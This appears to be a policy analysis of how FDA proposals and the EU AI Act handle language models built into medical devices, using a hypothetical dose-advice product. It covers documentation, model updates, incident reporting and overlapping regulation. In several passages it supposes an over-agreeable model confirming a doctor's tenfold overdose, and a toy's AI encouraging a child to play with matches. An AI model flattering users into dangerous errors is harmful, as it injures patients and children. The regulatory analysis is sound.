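Article 53(1)(b) requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must be enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

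The required list is mostly descriptive. It does not include results on medical tests or performance for different groups of patients, both of which the FDA would like to see in a master file. An integrator could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without such results, but the provider might answer that nobody could prepare them for every possible product.

The provider of a high-risk system can get more detail under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a component of the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The medical-software company could use it to ask for tests on dosing questions or early warning of known faults. This duty is part of the high-risk rules, so it will not help the company until August 2028.

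A legal right to an agreement does not give a small company much bargaining power. The model provider may offer the same standard terms to everyone, and the Act does not specify how much information is enough.

Article 75(3) applies when a national market surveillance authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. It can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which enforces access to the information. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant without delay, and within 30 days at most. Under the text published by the European Commission, the authority must keep the information confidential.

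Thirty days is short compared with the four months the AI Office has to decide whether to take up a national authority's complaint about a system it supervises. However, the AI Office decides what is relevant. Its staff know models, but a medical-device authority may be better able to recognise which training data or test result is relevant to a dosing error.

The table compares the routes, including the FDA's proposal.

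| Route | Who receives the information | When | Can the model provider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA master file for models (proposed) | FDA reviewers | When a device maker's application refers to the file | Yes |
| Article 53(1)(b) | The integrator | When it intends to use the model | No, apart from trade secrets and some open-source models |
| Article 25(4) | The integrator of a high-risk system | Under a written agreement | No, but the companies negotiate the details |
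| Article 75(3) | A national authority, through the AI Office | During an investigation | No |

### The dose software under both systems

Suppose the dose software is a medical device in the United States because it gives doctors a single dose based partly on continuous glucose readings. On the FDA's grid, it directs action and a mistake could have severe consequences, so the agency would presumably expect a lot of evidence.

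The medical-software company would benchmark the finished product on dosing cases and perhaps run it in shadow mode at a few hospitals. If the model provider had filed a master file and signed a letter of authorisation, the FDA's reviewer could check whether the benchmark cases had been in the training data and look for known faults. Without a file, the reviewer would have only the test results and whatever the company had learned from the provider. The FDA could ask for more tests or refuse to clear the software. Either decision would hurt the medical-software company much more than the provider that withheld the information.

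In the EU, the company would receive the Article 53 documents while designing the product. From August 2028 it would also have a written agreement with the model provider. A notified body would then assess the software before sale. Only market surveillance authorities can use Article 75(3), so the notified body has to rely mainly on what the company can show it.

If hospitals later reported dangerous doses, the national medical-device authority could open an investigation. It could ask the AI Office for the provider's evidence on over-agreeable behaviour and might have it within a month, but patients would already have been using the software by then. Under the FDA's proposal, a reviewer could see the same evidence before any hospital bought the product, but only if the provider chose to file.

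Combining EU law with the FDA's proposal would work better than either alone. The integrator needs to know about the model's weaknesses when it designs the software, as EU law provides, and the reviewer needs to see the confidential evidence before the product is sold, as the FDA proposes.

The company can also design the software so that less depends on the model. Innolitics describes a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. (The Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device, so the department apparently doesn't count this one.) A reviewer can check a fixed dosing formula line by line without knowing anything about the model's training. The model could still cause harm by assuring a doctor that overriding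 the formula is safe, but the reviewer would have a much narrower question to investigate.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An integrator that uses one of these open-weight models can run any test it likes and keep the same version for as long as it wants. It still cannot tell from the weights what data the developer used or which faults the developer found.

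Developers usually publish a model card, a document describing the model, but the cards vary greatly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

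The 75.2% figure probably makes the situation look better than it is, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related terms, and a card can use those terms without giving any evidence. They found that many cards warn of harmful output but do not describe the tests behind the warning or the conditions in which the model fails.

They also found that developers seldom disclose how other models influenced theirs. A developer may train a new model on an older one's answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's tendencies. If the older model agreed with its users too readily, the new one might too, and its developer might not know why. A master file from that developer would also be missing this information.

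The FDA's proposal would let a cloud platform file information about a model, which might help with open-weight models whose developers have no interest in medicine. The platform could describe the version it runs, its filters and its logs, but it would often know no more about the training data than the integrator does.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from giving integrators documents if they publish the weights and certain basic information and the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts open-source suppliers from its requirement for a written agreement, but that exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The maker of the dose software might therefore need a written agreement with a developer that owes it no documents and has never heard of it. Article 75(3) is also limited, because the AI Office can enforce access only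 to information that someone has kept.

### Providers that do not cooperate

A provider that sells access to a closed model can decline to submit a master file to the FDA. The device maker can then negotiate, switch to another model or rely on its own tests. Switching may be the most effective if enough device makers do it, but it requires at least one good model whose provider is willing to file.

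In the EU, a provider that doesn't give integrators the required documentation risks a fine. But it can formally comply and still disclose little by citing trade secrets. It could also forbid medical uses in its terms, and so avoid having to support them. The maker of the dose software would then have to find another provider, or break the terms and have no one to ask for help if something went wrong.

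## When the model changes after the product is approved

In 2017 the FDA held a hearing on a problem similar to the one a model provider's updates create for the dose software. A device company wanted to sell its device for a new use with another company's approved drug, but the drug company didn't want to take part. The device company would then depend on a drug that it didn't make and whose label it couldn't edit.

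### Devices that depend on another company's drug

Mercator MedSystems made a catheter with a small balloon that pushes a microneedle through the wall of a blood vessel, so a doctor can inject medicine into the surrounding tissue. The FDA had already cleared the catheter for delivering medicines in general. Mercator was studying it with dexamethasone, an old generic drug, to reduce inflammation after a doctor reopens a blocked artery. The drug's label did not cover that use.

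In the hearing transcript, FDA's *Devices Proposed for a New Use with an Approved, Marketed Drug* (2017), Mercator's founder, Kirk Seward, said the generic makers had no interest in changing their labels or letting Mercator refer to their master files. Many generic drugs sell for less than $10 a vial, and a new use brings new liability. If one maker had changed its label, its rivals could have sold their versions for the same use without taking on that liability.

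In its notice of the hearing, the FDA (2017) suggested approving the device on its own and leaving the drug's label as it was. The device company would have to:

- prove that the new use was safe and effective, by the standard that applies to drugs
- show that differences between the two labels would not lead to mistakes
- manage later changes to the drug
- collect reports of harm and respond to them
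- do all this without the drug company's confidential data.

The third condition most closely resembles the problem with AI models. The FDA suggested that a device company might show that the drug was unlikely to change, that any change was unlikely to affect the new use, and that periodic testing would keep the combination safe. The device company had to plan for unexpected changes because the drug company would not coordinate them with it or announce them in advance.

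*Devices Referencing Drugs* (Mezher, 2017) reports several objections from Khaudeja Bano, a senior safety leader at Abbott Diagnostics who was speaking in a personal capacity. The drug company might stop selling the drug for commercial reasons, leaving patients with a device but no drug to put in it. The drug's label might warn against the use that the device's label recommended. If patients were injured, two companies that did not talk to each other would have to carry out a recall, perhaps without knowing whether the drug, the device or the interaction between them had caused the injuries.

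Bradley Thompson spoke for the Combination Products Coalition, a group of about 25 drug, device and biological companies. He warned that an easy way to bypass the drug company would discourage cooperation. A drug company might also have refused to cooperate because its experts thought the new use was risky, and the FDA might never learn why. The first report of an injury might go only to the drug company, which would have no duty to pass it on. The coalition still thought the FDA's approach could work, but only for a very small number of products.

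The FDA abandoned the idea in May 2020. Its *Notice of Followup to Notice of Public Hearing and Request for Comments* (2020) cites the comments the agency received but gives no specific reason. According to *FDA abandons proposal for devices referencing drugs* (Mezher, 2020), device companies largely supported the idea, while the drug industry's main association called it "unworkable and potentially damaging to the public health".

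The maker of the dose software usually has a contract with the model provider, which is an advantage over Mercator. Its disadvantage is that the provider can change the model without asking any medical regulator. A drug company needs the FDA's approval for many changes to an approved drug, so a regulator at least knows about those changes.

### Updates, replacements and retirements

A provider can update a model under the same name, replace it with a newer one, or retire it and stop answering requests. It can also change the filters or the baseline instructions around the model, which may alter the answers even if the weights stay the same. Integrators have three main ways to protect themselves.

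**Version pinning** means asking for one fixed version of the model instead of whichever is newest. It gives the medical-software company time to test a new version before any doctor uses it. The company needs to check what the provider has promised to keep fixed, since a pinned version may have the same weights but new filters. Pinning ends when the provider retires the version.

A pinned model also keeps its faults. If the provider releases a version that is less likely to agree with its users, the dose software will keep endorsing doctors' mistakes until the company tests and adopts the new version. CTA, a US trade association for technology companies, warned the FDA that rules built for physical devices could hinder rapid safety updates.

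**Regression testing** means running the same cases on the old and new versions to see whether anything has got worse. The total score is not enough. Suppose the company has 2,000 dosing cases, 100 of them for patients with failing kidneys. If the new version gets 20 more of those 100 wrong and 20 fewer of the others wrong, the total score stays the same, but the model has become much more dangerous for those patients. The company should also run each case several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

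Innolitics proposed a nightly version of this test to the FDA in October 2024, to detect when a cloud company had changed a model without notice. A nightly test is useful, but doctors may have used the changed model for most of a day before the test detects the change.

A notice clause in the contract requires the provider to warn the integrator before changing the model. Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for update notices, version control, audit rights and help with incidents, and to plan for losing the model altogether. Thirty days' notice would be enough to rerun a set of test cases, but not to repeat a clinical study or obtain a regulator's decision.

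### Change control plans and the FDA's questions

A device maker in the United States may need a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get permission in advance. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

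Covington notes that the FDA authorised the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to do so.

These plans suit a company that retrains its own model and so knows what it intends to change, but the maker of the dose software doesn't know what the model provider will change next year. Hall Render sees this as a tension in the FDA's approach, since a company may be unable to specify changes to a generative product fully in advance.

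To get around this, the plan could specify the tests and leave the details of the update open. The company might commit to adopt a new version only if it passes every dosing test, including those for kidney patients and for doctors who insist on a wrong figure. This could work for a modest update by the same provider. It is a weaker safeguard when the company switches to a very different model, because the new model may fail in ways the old tests were not designed to find.

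In its discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA asked how companies should handle changes to a model after the product is approved. Arnold & Porter describes three sources of change: the device maker's own updates or retraining, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by an outside model developer. The controls the FDA is considering range from only having the company record a change in its internal quality system to requiring the FDA's authorisation first.

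The FDA also asked how a device maker should detect and respond to an outside developer's update. Covington reports that the agency mentioned contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The device maker could use its pre-approval tests as a baseline and repeat them after each change.

Under the existing quality rules, a change to a device's design triggers new testing after release, but Lenz notes that a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change by its maker. Lenz thinks the FDA may have to update those rules, and that some of its ideas for monitoring products after sale may need new legal powers.

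The FDA's questions concern medical devices. The toy maker holds no regulatory approval, so it can accept a model update overnight without telling any regulator.

### When the EU requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment must go through a new one after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this applies even if the current deployer keeps using the modified system.

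Recital 128 of the AI Act says that a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if another change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. Replacing the language model in the dose software would often make it a new system too, because the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and a different model could affect both.

The Act also leaves room for something like the FDA's change control plans. Its definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the system's provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. Article 43 makes a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider set out the changes in advance. The medical-software company could therefore describe how it will test and adopt new versions of the model, although a notified body might not accept a plan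 that doesn't specify what those versions will contain.

The law is less clear about changes that the model provider makes on its own. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this could turn the model provider into the provider of the dose software whenever an update affected the software's compliance. It seems unlikely that legislators wanted this, since the model provider may not know that the dose software exists. The medical-software company would be safer assuming that it remains responsible for the product and must find out about the update itself.

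### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

An integrator that modifies a model may also take on duties as the provider of a new model. These are separate from its duties for the finished product.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat an integrator as a model provider if it modifies a model using more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's. The threshold is indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise them.

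Suppose the original model has 200 billion parameters (the individual weights), and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion = 6 × 10^25 operations

One third of that is 2 × 10^25. The medical-software company now fine-tunes the whole model on one billion tokens of hospital records and dosing guidelines:

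6 × 200 billion × 1 billion = 1.2 × 10^21 operations

The company has used one fifty-thousandth of the original compute. It would have to do almost 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

Integrators often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk. One third of that is still nearly 2,800 times what the medical-software company used.

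Few integrators are therefore likely to become model providers. Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025, before the guidelines came out, that the AI Office expected very few companies that modify models to be covered.

A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, while a much larger amount might only improve the model's grasp of one language. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. This would catch more of the harmful changes, but each company would have to assess its own risks, and some would underestimate them.

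Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks, and that the company that modified it test the modified version in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run a failed case on both versions. If only the modified version fails, the modification is the likely cause.

This is a practical way to find out which company's contribution caused a bad answer, at least for fine-tuning. But it works only while someone still has the old version, so a provider that deletes a retired model may destroy the evidence.

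The fine-tuning for the dose software is far below the Commission's threshold for the company to become a model provider. But if the company did it after the software went on sale, it could still be a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment of the software.

### Following one wrong dose

Suppose the model provider releases an update that makes the model slightly more likely to agree with users. A doctor then enters a dose ten times too high, the dose software confirms it, and the patient is seriously injured.

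Someone first has to connect the injury with the software. The doctor chose the dose, so the hospital may record a prescribing error and report nothing about the software. This is a particular problem with an over-agreeable model, because every failure begins with a user's mistake.

If the hospital does suspect the software, US rules require it to report a serious injury to the medical-software company within ten working days. The company then has 30 days to report to the FDA. Neither the hospital nor the company has to tell the model provider.

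American law handles this better for combination products. When two companies hold separate FDA approvals or clearances for the parts of one combination product, 21 CFR Part 4 makes them share reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain other harmful events. A company that receives such a report must pass it to the other within five calendar days. If one company sells a drug and another sells its injector, both soon learn that a patient was hurt, even if neither yet knows which part caused the injury.

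The rule does not cover the dose software, which is not a combination product, and the model provider has no FDA approval for the model.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The provider usually has 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*).

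For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only about breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Software that regularly gave worse doses to one ethnic group might qualify. The medical-software company reports an ordinary overdose under medical-device law instead, normally within 15 days. This avoids two reports about the same injury, but the report goes to a device specialist and may not reach anyone who supervises AI.

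Under Article 75(1a), which lawmakers added in July 2026, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to that office instead of a national authority. The dose software would not use this route, regardless of who made it, because it is a medical device.

The incident-reporting route would cover a credit assistant that a model provider built on its own model. Under the text published by the European Commission, the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If the provider is in Ireland and the incident happens in Portugal, Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to send the report to Portugal.

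Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay. Of these duties, only this one falls on the model provider when the fault is in someone else's product. But the provider has to learn of the overdose first, and the Act does not require the medical-software company to tell the provider.

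| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Does it cover the overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Maker of the dose software | FDA | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 4 | Makers of the parts of a combination product | Each other | No |
| EU medical-device law | Maker of the dose software | Medical-device authority | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | Only if it involves a breach of fundamental rights |
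| AI Act, Article 75(1a) | Provider of a system that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Possibly, if the provider finds out |

The same update would also have reached the credit assistant and the toy. The bank would see some bad loans, which are not serious incidents under the AI Act. Unless the toy's AI was high-risk, the toy maker would have no duty under Article 73 to report that the toy had encouraged a child to play with matches.

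The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of incident reporting. Reporting should do this fairly well for faults in a single product, since authorities will notice several overdoses involving the same software. It is much less likely to reveal a fault in a model that many products share. Each authority would see only a few cases in its own field, and if the reports named only the products, it would have no reason to connect them.

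The model provider is probably best placed to notice the pattern, because complaints from different customers may reach it. But some customers may have forbidden it to read their conversations, and others may have blamed their own users.

A medical-device authority that suspected the model had contributed to the problem could use Article 75(3) to ask the AI Office for information about it. The AI Office might not learn of the problem until it received that request, and the authority would make the request only if it had already looked for causes beyond the doctor's mistake.

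## When two regulators review the same thing

Because the FDA assigns a lead center, most companies file only one application, but a second group of reviewers still examines the product. For example, the maker of an injector prefilled with medicine usually sends one application and receives one decision from the lead center. If the drugs center leads, its reviewers ask the devices center to check the spring, the needle and the instructions.

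### How one center consults another

In a typical consultation, the lead center sends the other center specific written questions about the parts of the application it can't judge alone. A reviewer there reads the relevant material and writes an assessment. If the reviewer needs more information from the company, the lead center normally passes on the request. The lead center then makes the decision. The FDA also has a closer arrangement, called collaborative review, in which each center is responsible for its own portion of the application.

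The reviewers mostly divide the work. Drug reviewers study the medicine and device reviewers study the injector, and neither group could easily do the other's work. Duplication is more likely on questions that involve both parts. For example, a thick liquid may move too slowly through a thin needle, so the dose a patient gets depends on both the liquid and the needle. Drug and device reviewers may each want a study of this and disagree about how the company should run it.

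Consultation can also cause delay. The consulted center has its own applications and deadlines, and a request about another center's product is easy to put off.

In October 2015 the FDA published a study of its consultation process that drew on its own staff's experience. Staff described procedures that differed between centers, requests that left the consulted reviewer unsure what the lead center wanted, and difficulty accessing files in another center's computer systems. The agency responded with a standard request form and deadlines for each step. It also set up a council of senior officials to settle policy questions about combination products.

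The study's staff accounts help identify where reviews got stuck, but they can't show how often this happened or how much time companies lost. Congress had already asked for figures in the 2002 law that created the Office of Combination Products. The law requires an annual report on the number of combination products under review, how many days assignments and reviews take, and how many reviews involve a consulting center.

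Those figures can show a backlog, but they don't reliably show duplicated work. Two centers can ask for the same evidence in different formats and still finish on time because the company does the extra work.

The reviewers in the 2015 study had trouble reading each other's files, even though they all had the same employer. Reviewers at separate agencies would start with less in common.

### One quality system for two sets of rules

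The FDA dealt with one kind of duplication more directly. It requires both drug and device manufacturers to run a quality system, a set of procedures for making a product consistently and correcting mistakes. The drug and device rules overlap a good deal, but each covers some things the other leaves out. A company making a prefilled injector had to satisfy both, and until 2013 no regulation explained how.

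The FDA's January 2013 rule lets a company choose either the drug rules or the device rules as its main system and add specified requirements from the other set. The rule is in 21 CFR Part 4, along with the later rule on sharing injury reports.

| If the company builds on | It must add |
|---|---|
| The drug rules | Management responsibility, design controls, control of suppliers, procedures for correcting and preventing faults, and installation and servicing where relevant |
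| The device rules | Testing of ingredients and containers, checks on how much product each batch yields, expiry dates, stability tests, testing before release, reserve samples, and tamper-evident packaging where relevant |

A drug company that starts making injectors can therefore keep its existing system, with some additions. For example, it has to add design controls, because the drug rules have no close equivalent to the device rules' requirements for planning and testing a design.

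This reduces paperwork without lowering the standard, because the company must still meet any requirement that appears in only one set of rules. To write the rule, the FDA had to identify which requirements in the two sets were equivalent, which was manageable because it had written and enforced both. The rule doesn't stop two reviewers from disagreeing about whether a particular design is safe.

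### What the AI Act adds to medical-device law

In the European Union, the dose software will come under two laws from August 2028: the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act.

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which advise on these laws, published MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance on how the laws fit together. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules, so the dates in the guidance are outdated, but most of the requirements it describes are unchanged. The table compares the main ones.

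| Subject | Medical-device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and works | Standards for training and test data, including checks for bias |
| Records | Technical documentation | Automatic logs of what the system did |
| Users | Safe design and clear instructions | Design that lets people oversee the system and resist relying on it too much |
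| After sale | Monitoring of safety and performance | Monitoring of continued compliance with the AI Act, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant |

The guidance tells companies to combine the work where they can. The medical-software company can keep one set of technical documents and one quality system, and sign one declaration that the product complies with both laws. The same notified body can assess the product under both.

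A test of whether the software calculates doses accurately could therefore count under both laws. A check for worse performance in one ethnic group might too, although the AI Act is more explicit about how the company must examine its data. Keeping automatic logs would often be extra work.

The AI Act's oversight requirement is the one most relevant to an over-agreeable model. A device reviewer might classify a doctor's wrong dose as user error. But the Act requires a company to design the system so that users can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. This gives a reviewer a reason to test what happens when the doctor is wrong and the model agrees.

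### What the second law costs

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and its partners. They estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. The medical-software company should pay much less, because medical-device law already requires it to have such a system. The figures are also forecasts from before the Act existed, so they don't show what companies have spent.

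There is better evidence that medical-device law is expensive by itself. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises an evaluation of the EU's two device regulations, one for medical devices and one for laboratory tests. The evaluation found that the regulations had improved safety and transparency, but at high and often disproportionate cost. It also found redundant reporting and needlessly duplicated work. About 90% of the EU's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, and the Commission warns that some may withdraw products or delay new ones.

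This evidence supports the view that device makers have little capacity for more paperwork, but it does not measure the effect of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. It also means that removing devices from the AI Act would leave most of the makers' present costs unchanged.

The capacity of assessment bodies may limit reviews more than money does. By December 2025, the EU had 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests. There were far fewer when the device regulations took effect, and lawmakers extended the deadlines for older devices several times, partly because of the resulting queues. For medical devices, those extensions end in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the risk class. The AI Act's high-risk rules for devices begin in August 2028, so the same bodies could be finishing reviews of older devices when the AI Act work begins.

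An exemption for existing products will reduce the rush. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin, its maker does not have to comply until it significantly changes the design, unless the system is intended for public authorities. If the company started selling the dose software in 2027, it could keep selling the same design, but switching to a very different language model might end the exemption.

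### Removing duties that another law already covers

The European Parliament and Council made several changes in July 2026 to reduce the overlap. The most ambitious is the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act. It allows the Commission to limit specific duties for high-risk AI in Section A products (those to which the Act applies directly, alongside the product law) if two conditions hold:

- the product law gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights
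- the change does not reduce the overall protection that the AI Act provides.

The Commission must do this by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers given by the Parliament and the Council. Each act must specify the AI systems it covers, the duties it limits and how far it limits them. Either the Parliament or the Council can block an act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not take effect until early February 2028, six months before the high-risk rules begin.

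The FDA did something similar in 2013, but the Commission has a harder job. The FDA compared two sets of rules about manufacturing, whereas the Commission has to compare the AI Act with 11 entries in Section A, covering products as different as toys, lifts and pacemakers. It will also have to decide what counts as equivalent. For example, device law and the AI Act both require risk management, but device law mainly covers physical safety. A dosing program could be safe on average and still serve one group of patients worse than others.

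The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Device law requires the medical-software company to control its suppliers, but doesn't oblige the supplier of a language model to cooperate. The Commission would have trouble arguing that device law is equivalent to Article 25(4) on this point, and it should not limit this duty.

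A less drastic change requires the Commission to issue guidance by 1 August 2027 on how companies can build the AI Act's requirements into the risk management, quality systems and documents they already have. The Commission must also, without undue delay, ask the EU's standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. Such standards will probably give companies more practical help than the guidance, but the standards bodies have already missed deadlines for the AI Act.

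Legislators have sometimes accepted compliance with one law as compliance with another. If a high-risk product meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This could help the toy maker if the toy's AI is high-risk, but not the medical-software company, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. That criticism is fair of the guidance, which explains options companies already had. But Article 2(13) could remove real duties, and nobody will know which until the Commission writes the delegated acts.

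### One application for assessment bodies

The July amendments also address duplication in how national authorities check notified bodies. Without them, a body that already assesses medical devices would have to go through a second full procedure before it could assess AI.

Such a body can now submit a single application and undergo one assessment covering both laws, but only if the product law provides for this. If it works under several Section A laws, it has to apply under the AI Act only once. The national authority responsible for the body under the product law handles the application, unless the country chooses another authority.

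Existing bodies can temporarily assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover if their earlier approval included checks on matters such as independence and competence. They must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

These measures should save time, but they don't increase the number of people who understand both intensive-care medicine and language models. A notified body with one such specialist can assess only a limited number of products, however quickly the body itself was approved.

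The shortage of standards could make this worse for other products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also follows standards or official specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Where these don't exist, the manufacturer may have to join the queue for outside assessment.

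### Machinery leaves the AI Act

Legislators treated machinery differently. They moved it from Section A to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and told the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

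In the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, the European Parliament and Council say that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Five recitals later, they justify the change for machinery by saying that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. Both statements could be true if the laws duplicate procedures and paperwork but set different requirements. But that would be a reason to simplify the procedures for every product, and the legislators give little explanation of why machines needed separate treatment.

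Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated paperwork, and that legislators removed the Act's safeguards before anyone had written replacements. In their example, a forklift's automatic brake fails to detect a colleague of the driver, and the driver has no record showing whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI.

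Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers may follow those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani accept that this will help during the transition. But they point out that a standard describes how to meet a legal requirement and cannot add one that is missing from the law. They want the Commission to publish a timetable and show how it will carry over each safeguard.

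The gap is narrower than their article's word "limbo" suggests. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have applied to machines before August 2028 anyway, so the driver has not lost a protection that was in force. The Machinery Regulation will also require an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protections as relocated, which will be mostly right if the Commission meets its deadline.

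If the Commission is late, toys and lifts will automatically come under the high-risk rules in August 2028, but machines won't. A similar gap could arise if the Parliament or the Council blocked the Commission's draft. The list of requirements to carry over also omits the duties of employers and other deployers, and it omits Article 25(4), so a forklift maker could lose its right to a written agreement with the company that supplies its AI model. Ståhl and Romani are right to want details well before the deadline.

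### Whether medical devices will follow

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed the same move for medical devices and laboratory tests, as part of a wider reform of the two device regulations. The German Medical Association (2026) reproduces the relevant article, which would delete points 11 and 12 from Section A and add the two regulations to Section B.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the AI Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would then stop applying to devices, but the Commission would have to take them into account in later rules under device law. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) treats the move as central to how the proposal would affect devices that use AI.

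In early 2026, while the Parliament was negotiating the July amendments, a draft from two parliamentary committees would have led to the same result by another route, abolishing Section A and moving devices to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk* warned that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give the label its meaning.

MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, saw the Parliament's position differently. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it argued that the Parliament had kept the high-risk requirements for devices and changed only the law through which companies would meet them. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to remain under both laws. MedTech Europe reported in May that the Council had prevailed, and called the reform of the device regulations "the critical vehicle" for addressing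 its remaining concerns.

So the question returned to the Commission's December 2025 proposal. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met, TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that devices were about to leave the AI Act with little public attention. TÜV-Verband represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies, so its members know the work well but also earn money from it.

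The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to the Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. TÜV-Verband was still warning about exemptions from the AI Act on the day of the vote, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the move.

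The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the proposal becomes law, and the Council defended the opposite arrangement only months earlier. Until they agree, medical devices stay in Section A and the dose software's maker has to prepare for both laws.

The industry has a reasonable case for a single set of rules. A company with one rulebook, one assessor and one authority spends less time reconciling definitions and can put more effort into testing. Medical authorities also understand how a dosing error can harm a patient. If the Commission copied every relevant AI requirement into device law, patients would lose little.

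The weakness is the timing. The German Medical Association wants the move to wait until the replacement rules for medical AI are in force, because otherwise neither set of rules would apply during the transition. This condition seems modest and would also address much of Health Action International's objection. A company that trusts the new rules to be equally strict has little reason to oppose the delay.

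The replacement rules would also need to cover more than the device. Under the current text for Section B products, the medical-software company would lose its right to a written agreement with the model provider. The medical-device authority could no longer use the AI Act to get information about the model through the AI Office. The Act would no longer require hospitals to arrange oversight and keep logs. The model provider would still have to give integrators basic documents, because that duty is tied to the model.

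Article 2(13) is a better way to reduce duplication than a move to Section B because it requires the Commission to show that device law gives equivalent protection before a duty stops applying.

### The case for keeping some overlap

Legal scholars in the United States have argued that overlap can be useful. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) explains why legislators might deliberately give two agencies authority over the same matter. The agencies then have a reason to compete, and legislators can use one agency's reports to check on the other.

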